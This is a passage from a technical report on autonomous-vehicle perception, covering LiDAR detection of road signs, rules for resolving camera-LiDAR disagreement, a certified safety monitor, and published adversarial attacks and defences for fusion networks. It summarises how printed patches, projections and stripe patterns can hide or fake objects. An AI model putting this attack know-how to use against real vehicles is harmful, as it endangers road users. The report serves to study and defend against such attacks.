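The entries for radar, thermal cameras and maps are inferred from what each one measures, not from tests of complete cars. Radar misses some real pedestrians, so the lack of a radar return is weaker evidence that nobody is there than a LiDAR return from the road beyond. A brick wall reflects radio waves well, whereas plastic foam lets most of them through. A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, and neither light nor ink looks like a warm body, though on a hot day the road can be as warm as skin. A map can't expose a wall with a picture of the road on it, because the map also shows a road at that place.

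### What a sign's brightness reveals

Road signs are unusually easy for LiDAR to detect. American rules require them to have retroreflective sheeting, and *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) explains that this sheeting returns both laser pulses and headlight beams, so points on a sign appear much brighter than their surroundings. *Improving Autonomous Vehicle Perception through Evaluating LiDAR Capabilities and Handheld Retroreflectivity Assessments* reports that 60 signs had an average brightness of 2,192 on the sensor's scale, compared with 625 for the areas around them.

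The averages are far apart, but the values vary a lot, with standard deviations of 520 and 391. If both follow a bell curve, a cut-off at 1,400 would reject about 6% of the signs and accept about 2% of the surroundings. Brightness is a good clue, but a system that relied on it alone would make many mistakes.

Brightness also helps a LiDAR detect signs from far away. In *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021), a LiDAR detected a stop sign out to 114.6 metres, but received only a single point from the front of a car without a licence plate at 30 to 50 metres. However, a LiDAR may detect a sign from only one or two points, which are too few to determine its shape.

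Beam spacing limits how much shape the LiDAR can measure. Texas A&M University's *Sign Detection with LIDAR* describes a shuttle with a Velodyne VLP-16, which has 16 beams and a nominal range of 100 metres, but puts the sensor's realistic limit for signs at about 25 metres. The beams are 2 degrees apart, so the vertical gap between them is about 3.5% of the distance. At 25 metres the gap is 87 centimetres, so a stop sign 75 centimetres across can fall between two beams.

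Newer LiDAR sensors have many more beams, but distance remains a problem. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, used recordings that the chip company Qualcomm had collected in more than 60 countries. Beyond 100 metres, they got only a handful of points on a sign even after combining several scans. Their LiDAR-based detector had an average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises with signs found and falls with false alarms, of 0.65 within 50 metres and 0.14 between 150 and 200 metres. Combining scans raised these scores to 0.68 and 0.20, but the ten extra scans came from later in the recording, so the method can label recorded drives but can't be used by a car on the road.

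The LiDAR can read the sign's lettering only if its points are closely spaced and the letters differ in brightness from the background. A dense LiDAR with beams 0.1 degrees apart produces rows of points 3.5 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so about seven rows cross a letter 25 centimetres high, which is enough for a crude outline. At 60 metres, only two rows cross the letter. Spacing alone therefore limits reading to a few tens of metres.

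LiDAR brightness readings often lack contrast too. *Deep Learning for Image and Point Cloud Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a review, says signs are easy to find in LiDAR data but hard to classify, because the points carry little texture. Most of the systems it covers find the sign with LiDAR and read it with the camera. *Improving Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports another brightness test, on 105 signs, in which the averages for three colour combinations were between 1,640 and 1,657. One reason may be saturation, which is similar to overexposure in a photograph. Oregon DOT (2018), the state's transport department, could not reliably measure how reflective its signs were because they exceeded the range of the LiDAR's brightness reading.

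The laser's wavelength matters as well. In *Polarimetric Full-Wavefield Coherent Lidar*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) scanned a small speed limit sign in a laboratory with an infrared laser at 1,550 nanometres. The lettering did not show up in the brightness image because the whole sign reflected that wavelength almost equally, but it did when they measured polarization, the direction in which the light waves vibrate. This shows that some lasers can detect the lettering, although the method reconstructs the image offline, point by point, and is a long way from use in traffic.

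A car can use an object's brightness to test whether it is a sign, even without reading it. Lazar and colleagues use a similar check. The back of a sign is dull, so when the camera's software labels a dim sign as front-facing, their software changes the label to "back of sign". This raised the share of correct "back of sign" labels from 81% to 83%.

The same test might expose a false sign. A billboard is as flat as a real sign, but ordinary paper and television screens are not retroreflective. The DiffSign posters that fooled two production cars would probably appear dim in LiDAR data, and a sticker on a real sign would leave a dim patch where it covers the sheeting. Nobody tried this in the experiments described so far, which targeted cameras. An attacker could respond by printing on reflective material. The test would also reject some real signs, such as electronic speed limits made of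 LEDs.

### What to do when two sensors disagree

A sensor that can refute a fake helps only if the car acts on that sensor's data. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each miss 1% of pedestrians and each raise a false alarm on 1% of empty stretches of road, and that their errors are independent. Under the agreement rule, the car reacts only when both sensors detect a pedestrian, so it misses 1.99% of pedestrians (1 − 0.99²). Under the any-sensor rule, it reacts when either sensor detects one, so it misses 0.01% (0.01²). False alarms occur on 0.01% of empty stretches under the agreement rule and 1.99% under the any-sensor rule.

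| Situation | Agreement rule | Any-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed, no attack | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| False alarms, no attack | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Pedestrians missed, camera deceived by a hiding attack | 100% | 1% |
| False alarms, camera deceived by a phantom | 1% | 100% |

Which rule is better depends on how rare pedestrians are and how much worse it is to hit one than to brake unnecessarily. In a hypothetical million stretches of road, of which 1,000 have a pedestrian in the car's path, the agreement rule misses about 20 pedestrians and causes 100 false alarms. The any-sensor rule misses 0.1 on average but causes about 19,900 false alarms, or roughly 1,000 extra for each additional pedestrian it detects. A designer who considers hitting someone more than 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily should choose the any-sensor rule, but the car will then brake for a phantom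 even though its LiDAR could show that nothing is there.

Real systems can weigh the evidence instead of counting votes. With the numbers above, a camera is 99 times as likely to report a pedestrian when one is there as when nobody is (99% against 1%), so a detection raises the chance of a pedestrian from 0.1% to about 9%. A LiDAR is 99 times as likely to detect nobody when the road is empty as when a pedestrian is there, so if it detects nobody, the chance falls back to 0.1%. If the car has a radar that misses 40% of pedestrians instead of the LiDAR, the radar's failure to detect anyone lowers the chance only from 9% to about 4%, and most people would want a car to brake at those odds. The Tesla that slowed for a projected pedestrian may have done so for this reason.

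Fog, distance and parked cars hide people from both sensors at once, so the calculations are optimistic in assuming independent errors. If each sensor misses half of the pedestrians that the other misses, the any-sensor rule misses 0.5% of pedestrians, fifty times as many as in the table, and the agreement rule misses 1.5%.

Sensors also disagree when there is no attack. Lazar and colleagues found that a shift of less than a degree between camera and LiDAR, or a timing error of a few milliseconds, could stop a sign's LiDAR points from lining up with its camera image. An error of half a degree moves a point sideways by 17 centimetres at 20 metres and by 87 centimetres at 100 metres, which is more than the width of a stop sign. A car that treated every such mismatch as an attack would raise frequent false alarms.

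### A monitor that asks for proof

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter arrangement, in which the car's main software has to prove that driving on is safe. The software submits a "certificate" containing the planned action and selected sensor readings that support it. A small separate program, the monitor, checks the certificate and stops the car if the certificate fails.

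The certificate for the road ahead is a set of LiDAR points covering the lane. The monitor checks that no point is closer than the car's stopping distance, that the points reach both edges of the lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough. If no gap is wider than 20 centimetres, for example, at least one pulse must have hit any object wider than that. The vertical gaps must also be small enough, so the guarantee covers only objects that are both wide and tall enough. The main software can leave out points that it classifies as snowflakes, but if it leaves out the points on a real obstacle, the remaining gap is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

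Checking a certificate is much simpler than producing one. The monitor needed only 32 lines of code, which the team proved correct by hand, while the software that filtered the snow and built the certificate needed 2,162. The researchers tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and thin plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti, but it rejected the certificate when they altered the main software to ignore the cables.

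Another version combined camera and LiDAR to check lane lines. The team was thinking of a Tesla that nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because it mistook a streak of reflected sunlight for a lane line. To imitate this, they laid one strip of tape on the floor and raised another on a platform, so that the two looked like a normal lane to the camera. The main software had to submit LiDAR points along both lines to the monitor, which rejected the lane because the points on the raised tape were above the ground.

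This is a good example of one sensor catching another's mistake, but the guarantee is weaker than for obstacles. The monitor uses the main software's calculation of where the ground is without checking it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is unreliable on steep or very uneven roads. They describe one arrangement of tape and give no error rate.

Of the four fakes, the monitor would handle the painted wall best, because no selection of genuine LiDAR points could show a clear road through it. It would not help with a projected pedestrian. The LiDAR data would provide a valid certificate for driving on, but the monitor only blocks unsafe actions, so the main software could still brake for the phantom.

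Projected lane lines, like those that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane, would also pass the height check, because light on asphalt is level with the ground. The brightness of the LiDAR return could help expose them, since they would lack the reflective paint of real markings. Oregon DOT succeeded in measuring painted road markings by LiDAR, though it failed with signs. The monitor on the model car did not use brightness.

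### A camera that checks the LiDAR

LiDAR detectors also make mistakes, for example when a bush or fence produces a cloud of points much like a car's. *VaLID* (Vats, Nizam and Davis, 2024) reverses the roles and uses the camera to check LiDAR detections. It starts with the boxes drawn by a LiDAR detector and looks for a camera box that overlaps each one. A small network then receives the positions of both boxes, their confidence scores and the amount of overlap, with zeros for the camera's values if the camera found nothing. It outputs the probability that the LiDAR detection is real.

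When training the network, the team treated rejecting a real car as ten times as serious as accepting a false one. The system discards the detections that the network rejects and multiplies the confidence of the others by the probability the network assigns them. A detection with a confidence of 0.8 and a probability of 0.6 ends up with a confidence of 0.48.

On KITTI, a standard collection of driving scenes from Germany, the method removed 63.9% of false detections on average, but it also removed some correct ones. With one pair of detectors, false detections in the hardest set of scenes fell from 3,620 to 965, and correct ones fell from 5,364 to 5,278, a loss of 1.6%. With another pair, the loss was 4%. Losses of that size matter for avoiding collisions, though many vehicles in the hard scenes are far away or partly hidden. General-purpose camera detectors that had never been trained on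 KITTI worked about as well as a specialised one, so a carmaker might be able to add such a check without building a new detector.

Vats and colleagues did not test *VaLID* against attacks, but its design suggests how it would respond. Every object has to begin as a LiDAR detection, so a phantom that fools only the camera never enters the system. A hiding attack on the camera is more worrying. The network has learned that LiDAR detections without a matching camera box are often false, so it might discard a real car. In effect, *VaLID* is a soft agreement rule, with the strengths and weaknesses in the table above.

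### Maps and speed assistance

LiDAR and radar cannot recover the original number on an altered speed limit sign, but a map can supply it if it stores the limit for each road. Stickers and projectors do not change the stored limit. Mobileye pointed to maps when it defended its camera after McAfee used tape to make the camera misread a speed limit sign.

Intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or eases off the accelerator, has made this combination common in Europe. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required such systems in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. They may get the limit from the camera's reading of signs, roadside signals, an electronic map, or a combination of these. A wrong reading leads to an unwanted warning or some resistance in the pedal, but the driver can always override both. The driver can also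 switch the system off, though it comes back on the next time the car starts.

The regulation's article on speed assistance doesn't set a priority between camera and map when they disagree, and each way of choosing has a drawback. Preferring the camera suits roadworks, where the sign is newer than the map, but leaves the car open to every altering attack described earlier. Preferring the map protects against these attacks but misses new limits at roadworks. Taking the lower of the two limits would have prevented the jump from 35 to 85 mph that McAfee's tape caused, but the car would still accept the 30 km/h limit that Ben-Gurion researchers hid in a lottery advertisement. On a motorway, a falsely low limit is more dangerous than a falsely high one.

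A map is better at exposing attacks that hide a stop sign than attacks that make a false one appear. If the map lists a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect, the car has a good reason to slow down. If the camera detects a sign that isn't on the map, the sign may be false, but it may also be real and too new to have been mapped.

Maps can also help a car decide whether a sign applies to it. Lazar and colleagues used the position of the lanes to separate relevant signs from those on neighbouring roads. Their better method kept 89% of the relevant signs and discarded the other 11%, so this kind of filter can hide a real sign even without an attacker. Of the signs it kept, 36% were irrelevant. Every use of a map also depends on the car knowing its position, since an error of a few metres can place it on a service road beside the motorway.

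### Stripes, warmth and other ways to mislead the check

A car without LiDAR can measure distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same detail in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. If the cameras are b metres apart, the focal length is f pixels and the shift is d pixels, the distance is f × b / d metres. With f = 1,000 and b = 0.3, the back of a car 30 metres ahead shifts by 10 pixels.

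Repeated patterns disrupt the matching because each stripe looks like the next. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 15 or 5 pixels instead of 10. The car ahead then seems to be 20 or 60 metres away instead of 30.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments with this effect, led by the computer scientist Sara Rampazzi. Her team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger automatic braking. Every kind of system the team tried had this weakness, including conventional software and neural networks. Rampazzi stressed that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

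The announcement gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often a car would brake. To defend against the attack, the team gave conventional software an extra step that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing a wrong match, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. This seems more promising than training on more striped objects, because more examples can't remove an ambiguity that is in the images themselves.

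Thermal cameras can also be fooled. They measure heat, so a warmed panel in the shape of a person could pass for a pedestrian, and thick insulation could hide a real one. An attacker can also deceive LiDAR by sending it false pulses of light. A second sensor provides protection mainly because attacking it takes different equipment from attacking the visible-light camera.

### Sensors on the road in 2026

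Driverless cars generally carry enough sensors to run all these checks. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, six radars and four LiDARs, and uses a detailed map. Zoox's robotaxis have thermal cameras as well.

Consumer cars vary much more in their sensors. Many models combine a forward camera with radar, and several Chinese carmakers add a LiDAR above the windscreen. Tesla relies on cameras, both in the cars it sells and in its robotaxis, so its software has to recognise a projection or a painted wall from the images alone.

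## Fusion networks when only the camera is attacked

With an agreement rule or an any-sensor rule, engineers know beforehand what the car will do when its camera and LiDAR disagree. Most research systems instead merge the two sensors' data inside one neural network, whose response is much harder to predict. A flat printed patch changes the camera's data but hardly changes the LiDAR's, which gives a LiDAR-only network an advantage over both fused and camera-only networks. In experiments, fused networks have usually resisted such attacks somewhat better than camera-only ones.

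### How image features get a position

A fusion network first turns the camera image into a grid of features, which are numbers describing what each small area looks like. It then matches these features with the LiDAR data, often by projecting every LiDAR point onto the image. If a point is X metres to the right of the camera and Z metres ahead, it lands f × X / Z pixels to the right of the image's centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead lands 100 pixels to the right of the centre. The network copies the features there and attaches them to the point, which then carries information about appearance as well as position.

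Other networks merge the data in a bird's-eye view, a grid that represents the road from above. LiDAR points go straight into its cells because their positions are known. A pixel gives only a direction, so the network has to estimate the distance at which to place its features. Some recent designs instead use attention, a mechanism that learns which parts of the image to use for each possible object.

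Whichever method the network uses, false image features end up mixed with correct LiDAR features. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, describe the effect with a simplified network whose next layer computes weighted sums of both kinds. If an attack changes one image feature by Δ, each fused feature c becomes

c′ = c + w × Δ

where w is the weight that the network gives to that image feature. A small weight reduces the damage, but an attacker can make up for it with a large Δ.

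Suppose a network looks for a car ahead by computing L − 0.3E, where L is the LiDAR's evidence for a solid object and E is the image's evidence for empty road. It reports a car if the result is above 0.5. In ordinary photographs, E lies between 0 and 1, so when the LiDAR clearly detects an object (L = 1), the result is at least 0.7 and the network reports the car. But E is not limited to that range, and a computed pattern that raises it to 2 lowers the result to 0.4. The network then misses the car, even though the LiDAR data are correct and have more than three times the image's weight.

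Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, found much the same in AVOD, a real fusion network. When they combined images from 600 scenes with LiDAR data from other scenes, the network still correctly detected 91% of the objects in the LiDAR data, so it evidently relied mostly on LiDAR. Yet small digital changes to the image alone hid 94% of vehicles. Attempts to create a false vehicle succeeded 89% of the time, although they needed changes more than four times as large. The team discarded any candidate box without LiDAR points, so false vehicles appeared only where the LiDAR had detected some surface.

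### Compared with a single sensor

To find out whether fusion helps, Wang, Wu and colleagues built four versions of the detector YOLOv4 for *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020). One used only the camera and one only the LiDAR. The third, an early-fusion version, received the LiDAR's distances as extra channels alongside red, green and blue. The fourth processed the sensors separately and merged their features shortly before the final detection step. The paper calls this late fusion, but this report calls it feature-level fusion because it does not combine the sensors' finished detections.

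Without an attack, the early-fusion version had a mean average precision (the average precision score described earlier, averaged over object types) of 0.361 on 202 test frames from Waymo's data. The feature-level version scored 0.350, the camera alone 0.322 and the LiDAR alone 0.238. When the researchers altered the images, both fused versions still scored higher than the camera-only version. Early fusion was much more robust than feature-level fusion when the attack could change every pixel, but the difference nearly vanished when it could change only the pixels on cars, which is closer to what a sticker does.

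Fusion compares less favourably with LiDAR alone. A LiDAR-only network scores 0.238 however much an attacker alters the image, so any attack that pushes a fused network below that score makes using the camera worse than having no camera at all.

Cheng and colleagues' study shows how much a network can gain and lose by adding a camera. They attacked six camera-LiDAR networks on nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with six cameras, a LiDAR and radars. In one test, they digitally placed a 1 by 1 metre patch on the rear of a vehicle ahead, covering about a ninth of it. The table compares the networks' published precision on ordinary data with how far the patch lowered their confidence scores for the target vehicle. It omits the sixth network, PointAugmenting, for which the paper gives no single-sensor scores.

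| Network | Camera only | LiDAR only | Both | Fall in target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.664 | 69% |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.227 | 0.649 | 0.679 | 76% |
| UVTR | 0.362 | 0.609 | 0.654 | 79% |
| TransFusion | – | 0.655 | 0.689 | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | – | 0.692 | 0.699 | 83% |

Cameras added only 0.007 to DeepInteraction's precision, but the patch lowered the target's average score from 0.66 to 0.11. In all six fused networks, the average score fell below 0.3, the minimum Cheng and colleagues accepted as a valid detection. The score fell by 90% in BEVFormer, a camera-only network tested for comparison, so fusion gave only modest protection, and almost none in TransFusion. However, the test favoured the attacker because the team computed the patch on the first half of a drive and tested it on the second half, with the same vehicle ahead.

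Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, compared a fused network called MMF with a LiDAR-only detector. They simulated an object on the roofs of other vehicles and adjusted its shape and colours until the network missed the vehicle underneath. The same object had to work on every vehicle in a dataset. It appeared in the data from both sensors, but the team could optimise it against only the image half of the network, which comes close to a camera-only attack. These are the shares of previously detected vehicles that each network then missed, on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger collection from North American cities:

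| Network and object | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Fused, random object | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Fused, optimised against the LiDAR half | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Fused, optimised against the image half | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| LiDAR-only, optimised against it | 31.9% | 23.8% |

Adding a camera to a LiDAR detector made it much harder to hide a vehicle by attacking the LiDAR input, but it also let the attacker target the images. On XENITH, the images were much easier to attack than the LiDAR input. On KITTI, attacking the images hid fewer vehicles than attacking the LiDAR-only detector did, so the paper's conclusion that images make a network more vulnerable depends on the dataset.

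The team also counted an object as missed unless the detected box and the true one shared at least 70% of the area they covered together. Under this strict test, a box for a 4.5-metre car fails if it is about 80 centimetres too far forward, so a "missed" car may still have been detected close to its true position.

Wang, Wu and colleagues concluded that fusion increases robustness, while Tu and colleagues concluded that it can reduce it. Both can be right because they tested different attacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared networks under an attack on the same sensor, where a second sensor helps. Tu and colleagues let the attacker choose the weaker half of the fused network.

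### Effects beyond the patch

A patch can also hide objects that it doesn't touch. Cheng and colleagues digitally placed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road, 7 metres in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. BEVFusion-PKU's mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and its average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. BEVFusion-MIT also lost more than a third of its precision. The patch had almost no effect on the other four fusion networks or the camera-only one.

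The difference probably comes from the part of the network that processes the image. Both vulnerable networks used a transformer, which combines information from all over the picture. Several of the resistant ones used a ResNet, whose basic operation covers only 3 by 3 neighbouring positions at a time. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, the image areas most sensitive to changes shrank towards the objects. They recommend ResNet as the safer choice, but it helps only against patches placed away from objects, and the ResNet networks still missed vehicles that carried a patch.

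The road patch had a short range. A larger version, 3 by 5 metres, cut BEVFusion-PKU's precision by 59% to 71% at 7 to 9 metres, but by only 9% at 9.5 metres and almost nothing at 10. This could endanger pedestrians in front of a car about to pull away, but it wouldn't keep a car approaching at speed from detecting them. A patch 1 metre square on a vehicle ahead still lowered the target's score by 78% at 15 metres.

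For a physical test, the team printed the road patch and photographed three volunteers standing beyond it, in the same positions as pedestrians in a nuScenes scene. They replaced the front camera's images in 30 frames with these photographs and kept the original LiDAR data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. This confirms that the patch still works when printed, but no LiDAR scanned the scene with the patch in it, and no car drove towards the patch.

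In Tu and colleagues' study, an object on a car's roof made the fusion network report false vehicles far behind the car. When the network projects LiDAR points onto the image, a point on a wall 60 metres away can land a few pixels from a car roof 15 metres away. An error of a few pixels then gives the wall point the image features of the roof object, and if those features are strong enough, the network reports a vehicle at the wall.

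Such errors happen easily. Each image feature draws on an area larger than one pixel, so the object influences features beyond its own outline. The sensors also record at different moments, because a LiDAR scans continuously while a camera takes separate pictures. If a car is turning at 20 degrees a second and a LiDAR point is 50 milliseconds older than the image, the point's direction is off by 1 degree, or about 17 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

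### If the attacker doesn't know the network

The success rates above come from white-box attacks, which *Agent-OBJ* (2026), a study of attacks on fusion, calls unrealistic. Tu and colleagues also computed objects on a network trained with one dataset and tested them on a network trained with the other. These objects hid 13% to 14% of vehicles, compared with 5% to 6% for random objects. Wang, Wu and colleagues likewise found that transferred image attacks were weaker than white-box ones.

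An attacker may not need to know how a network combines its inputs. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, report that attacks computed on a single-sensor network also worked on fused ones. Cheng and colleagues report that the driverless-car systems Apollo and Autoware detect objects separately for each sensor and then merge the results. In these systems, a patch corrupts only the camera's detections, and its effect on the car depends on how much weight the system gives them.

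### Radar in place of LiDAR

Many consumer cars have radar but no LiDAR. Radar provides far fewer points than LiDAR, so a network trained on camera and radar data may depend more on the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nuScenes data on two networks that detect objects and three that estimate the distance of everything in the image.

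The team degraded one sensor at a time. Eight attacks on the camera blurred or distorted the front image, as dirt, vibration or an extra lens might. Three attacks on the radar gave its points false distances, added false points or removed real ones. The table shows how much the detectors' precision fell, or how much the average distance error grew, at the strongest setting of three of these attacks:

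| Network | Camera blurred | Radar distances 200% off | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection) | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN (detection) | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA (distance), more accurate version | +130% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave (distance) | +417% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN (distance) | +96% | +17% | +2% |

The camera mattered more than radar in all five networks and for both tasks. Radar mattered more for estimating distance, which it measures directly, than for detecting objects. Zhou and colleagues explain that the detectors typically find candidate objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match them. A false radar point with no matching object in the image therefore has little influence.

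Such filtering protects a network against false radar data, but it also makes the network dependent on the camera, because a correct radar point can't restore an object that the network has missed in the image.

The detection figures probably understate the effect of the camera attacks, because the team degraded only the front camera and nuScenes has five others. RADIANT's precision levelled off at about 0.27 under seven of the eight camera attacks, possibly because the network missed nearly everything in the front image but still detected objects in the others.

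Unlike a sticker, blur damages the whole image and has no particular target. The tests therefore measure how much these networks depend on a clear picture, but don't show what a carefully computed patch would do. The paper doesn't compare the fused networks with camera-only or radar-only versions, so it can't show whether the radar helped.

### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training has had very uneven results with fusion networks. Wang, Wu and colleagues first trained their networks on altered images alone. The early-fusion network's precision on ordinary Waymo frames dropped from 0.361 to 0.200, and it became less robust to image attacks, except those so strong that every network failed. This training also made the fused networks much more vulnerable to attacks on LiDAR data, which had been left unaltered. Training on altered LiDAR data made most of them more vulnerable to image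 attacks, though the effect was smaller.

Some of the lost robustness is lost accuracy, since a network that scores 0.200 without an attack can hardly score well under one. Accuracy fell partly because the attacks used in training could change the whole image. One network learned to draw boxes so large that they contained the car but no longer showed where it ended. Training with attacks that altered only the pixels on the cars did less harm.

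Joint adversarial training, which alters both sensors' data at once, made the early-fusion network only slightly more robust to attacks on a whole image or a whole point cloud than the same network without adversarial training. The feature-level version was still less robust to image attacks than its counterpart without adversarial training. Joint training helped AVOD more, making it far more robust to image attacks than training on altered LiDAR data alone did. Park and colleagues also tested adversarial training on AVOD. It cut the success rate of their hiding attack from 94% to 63% and that of their appearing attack from 89% to 51%, but reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat.

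Tu and colleagues had the best results. They trained MMF on XENITH while repeatedly updating the roof object, which appeared in both sensors' data. The share of attacks that hid a vehicle or created a false one fell from 49.8% to 15.0%, while ordinary precision dropped only about half a point from 84.6%. These results are probably due to training against one narrow kind of attack, and they warn that the protection may not extend to others.

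They then added feature denoising, which replaces each image feature with an average weighted towards similar features elsewhere in the picture. Genuine features usually resemble many others and change little, while isolated false ones shrink. This reduced the attack's success rate further, to 10.8%. Compressing the image beforehand had almost no effect.

Neither defence worked well against the distant false vehicles. Together they cut the share of hidden vehicles from 43.2% to 3.6%, but they cut the share of attacks that created a false vehicle only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Training can make features harder to corrupt, but it can't correct a LiDAR point that received its features from the wrong pixel.

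All three teams tested adversarial training against attacks that used the network's internal workings. Wang, Wu and colleagues computed new attacks on the retrained networks, and Park and colleagues ran their attack again on each defended version. Tu and colleagues present their results as attacks against the defences, which implies a new object for each defended network, but they don't describe making one.

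### Estimating reliability and checking consistency

A network could also reduce the influence of a sensor that seems unreliable. Zhou and colleagues propose estimating the uncertainty of the camera and the radar continuously and weighting their features accordingly. They recognise that an attacked sensor can be confident and wrong, so they would also measure how far the sensors disagree, for example with

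disagreement = |camera distance − radar distance| / (camera uncertainty + radar uncertainty)

If the camera puts a car at 40 metres with an uncertainty of 3 metres, and the radar puts it at 20 metres with an uncertainty of 1 metre, the 20-metre difference is five times their combined uncertainty of 4 metres, far more than ordinary error would explain. With only two sensors, this doesn't show which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and checking which sensor departs from the prediction. That could expose a sudden change, but a sticker is already on the object when the car first detects it. They present all this as a direction for research and did not test it.

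Yang and colleagues tested both ideas, and they avoided a tied vote by using three inputs from KITTI: a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a second depth map computed from a pair of cameras. They added a small "odd-one-out" network that compares the three sets of features and estimates the probability that each one is inconsistent with the others. The main network combines the features in four ways, once with all three inputs and once with each input left out, and weights the four results by those probabilities. If the odd-one-out network estimates a 90% probability that the image is inconsistent, the version without the image gets 90% of the weight.

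For comparison, the team tested gating, which weights each sensor's features without explicitly looking for the odd one out. It also tested two ordinary ways of merging features, and networks that never received the attacked input. These are average precision scores in per cent:

| Method | Cars, no attack | Cars, image attacked | Pedestrians, image attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the features | 93.5 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
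| Averaging the outputs | 93.6 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| Gating, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Odd-one-out network | 90.6 | 85.1 | 73.9 |
| Network without the image | – | 90.4 | 80.1 |

The ordinary networks still made errors when one input was false and the other two were correct. A simple average shows why, since one extreme value can outweigh the others. If two inputs give a possible car scores of 4 and 5 and the attacked image gives it −30, the average is −7.

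The odd-one-out defence is the most convincing of those built into fusion networks, because it recovered most of the lost precision even though the team computed its attacks with full knowledge of the defended network. It also needed little extra training, since only 3% of the network's parameters had to change. But the attacks were digital and used only ten optimisation steps per image, so an attacker who ran more steps might do better. The stereo depth map also comes from cameras, so interference with the cameras could corrupt two of the three inputs.

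None of these defences comes with a proof of robustness. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists MMCert, a certified defence for networks with several inputs, but MMCert was tested on videos of human actions and pictures of food.

### What carries over to signs

These experiments concern vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, whose shape a LiDAR can measure. A sign's shape and position are also measurable, so fusion should give some protection against hiding attacks. With this in mind, Lazar and colleagues designed a sign detector that uses LiDAR distance and brightness along with the image. They mention adversarial attacks as one weakness of using cameras alone. Their complete system missed 0.49% of signs on ordinary drives, but this figure doesn't show how it would respond to a sign with adversarial stickers.

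Fusion probably protects sign recognition less than it protects vehicle detection. Lazar and colleagues first tried a network that depended more heavily on LiDAR, but abandoned it partly because distant signs returned so few points. Their final version supplements the image with LiDAR. In that respect it resembles the camera-radar networks, in which the sparser radar data could do little to make up for a bad image.

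Fusion offers almost no protection against altering attacks. If stickers make the image features of a 35 mph sign resemble those of an 85 mph sign, the LiDAR features fit both readings, so a consistency check cannot detect a conflict. Results from Yang and colleagues support this, because their odd-one-out network worked less well when its inputs shared less information. On KITTI, it correctly identified an attacked image 93.5% of the time and wrongly flagged clean inputs 3.8% of the time. On kitchen videos, where picture, motion and sound carry partly different information, the figures were 73.4% and 33.2%.

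*Deep Learning for Image and Point Cloud Fusion in Autonomous Driving* describes systems that find traffic signs with LiDAR and read them with the camera. Stickers that make an image detector miss a sign wouldn't hide it from these systems. But their classifier receives an image cropped closely around the sign, much like the images in which Eykholt and colleagues' stickers fooled classifiers in 2017. Reliable LiDAR detection could therefore make the sign easier to misread.

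The result of an appearing attack may depend on which LiDAR measurements the network receives. A printed poster has a real surface, so it would pass Park and colleagues' requirement that every detection contain LiDAR points. A network that also receives the brightness of the LiDAR returns could learn to reject dull paper, but probably only if its training data included such posters.

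## Attacks that deceive camera and LiDAR together

A printed stop sign can pass a cross-check between camera and LiDAR because it is a real board, but a pedestrian or a car is harder to fake. To pass any cross-check, an appearing attack must make both sensors detect the same object at the same place and time, and a hiding attack must make both miss the same object.

Deceiving one sensor is enough for an appearing attack under an any-sensor rule, or for a hiding attack under an agreement rule. Deceiving both sensors works under either rule, but two separate attacks have to succeed at once. If a sticker hid an object from the camera 80% of the time and a second attack independently hid it from the LiDAR 50% of the time, both sensors would miss it only 40% of the time. *Agent-OBJ* also describes attacks on both sensors as harder than attacks on one.

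### One shape for two sensors

An attacker can avoid this coordination problem with a single object that affects both sensors. Unlike paint, a change of shape moves the LiDAR points, and it also alters the object's outline and shading in the image. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this to design objects that both sensors miss.

Their software starts with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, whose surface consists of small triangles. It moves the corners of the triangles, calculates what a camera and a LiDAR would record with the object in a real street scene, and runs both detectors on the result. The search minimises

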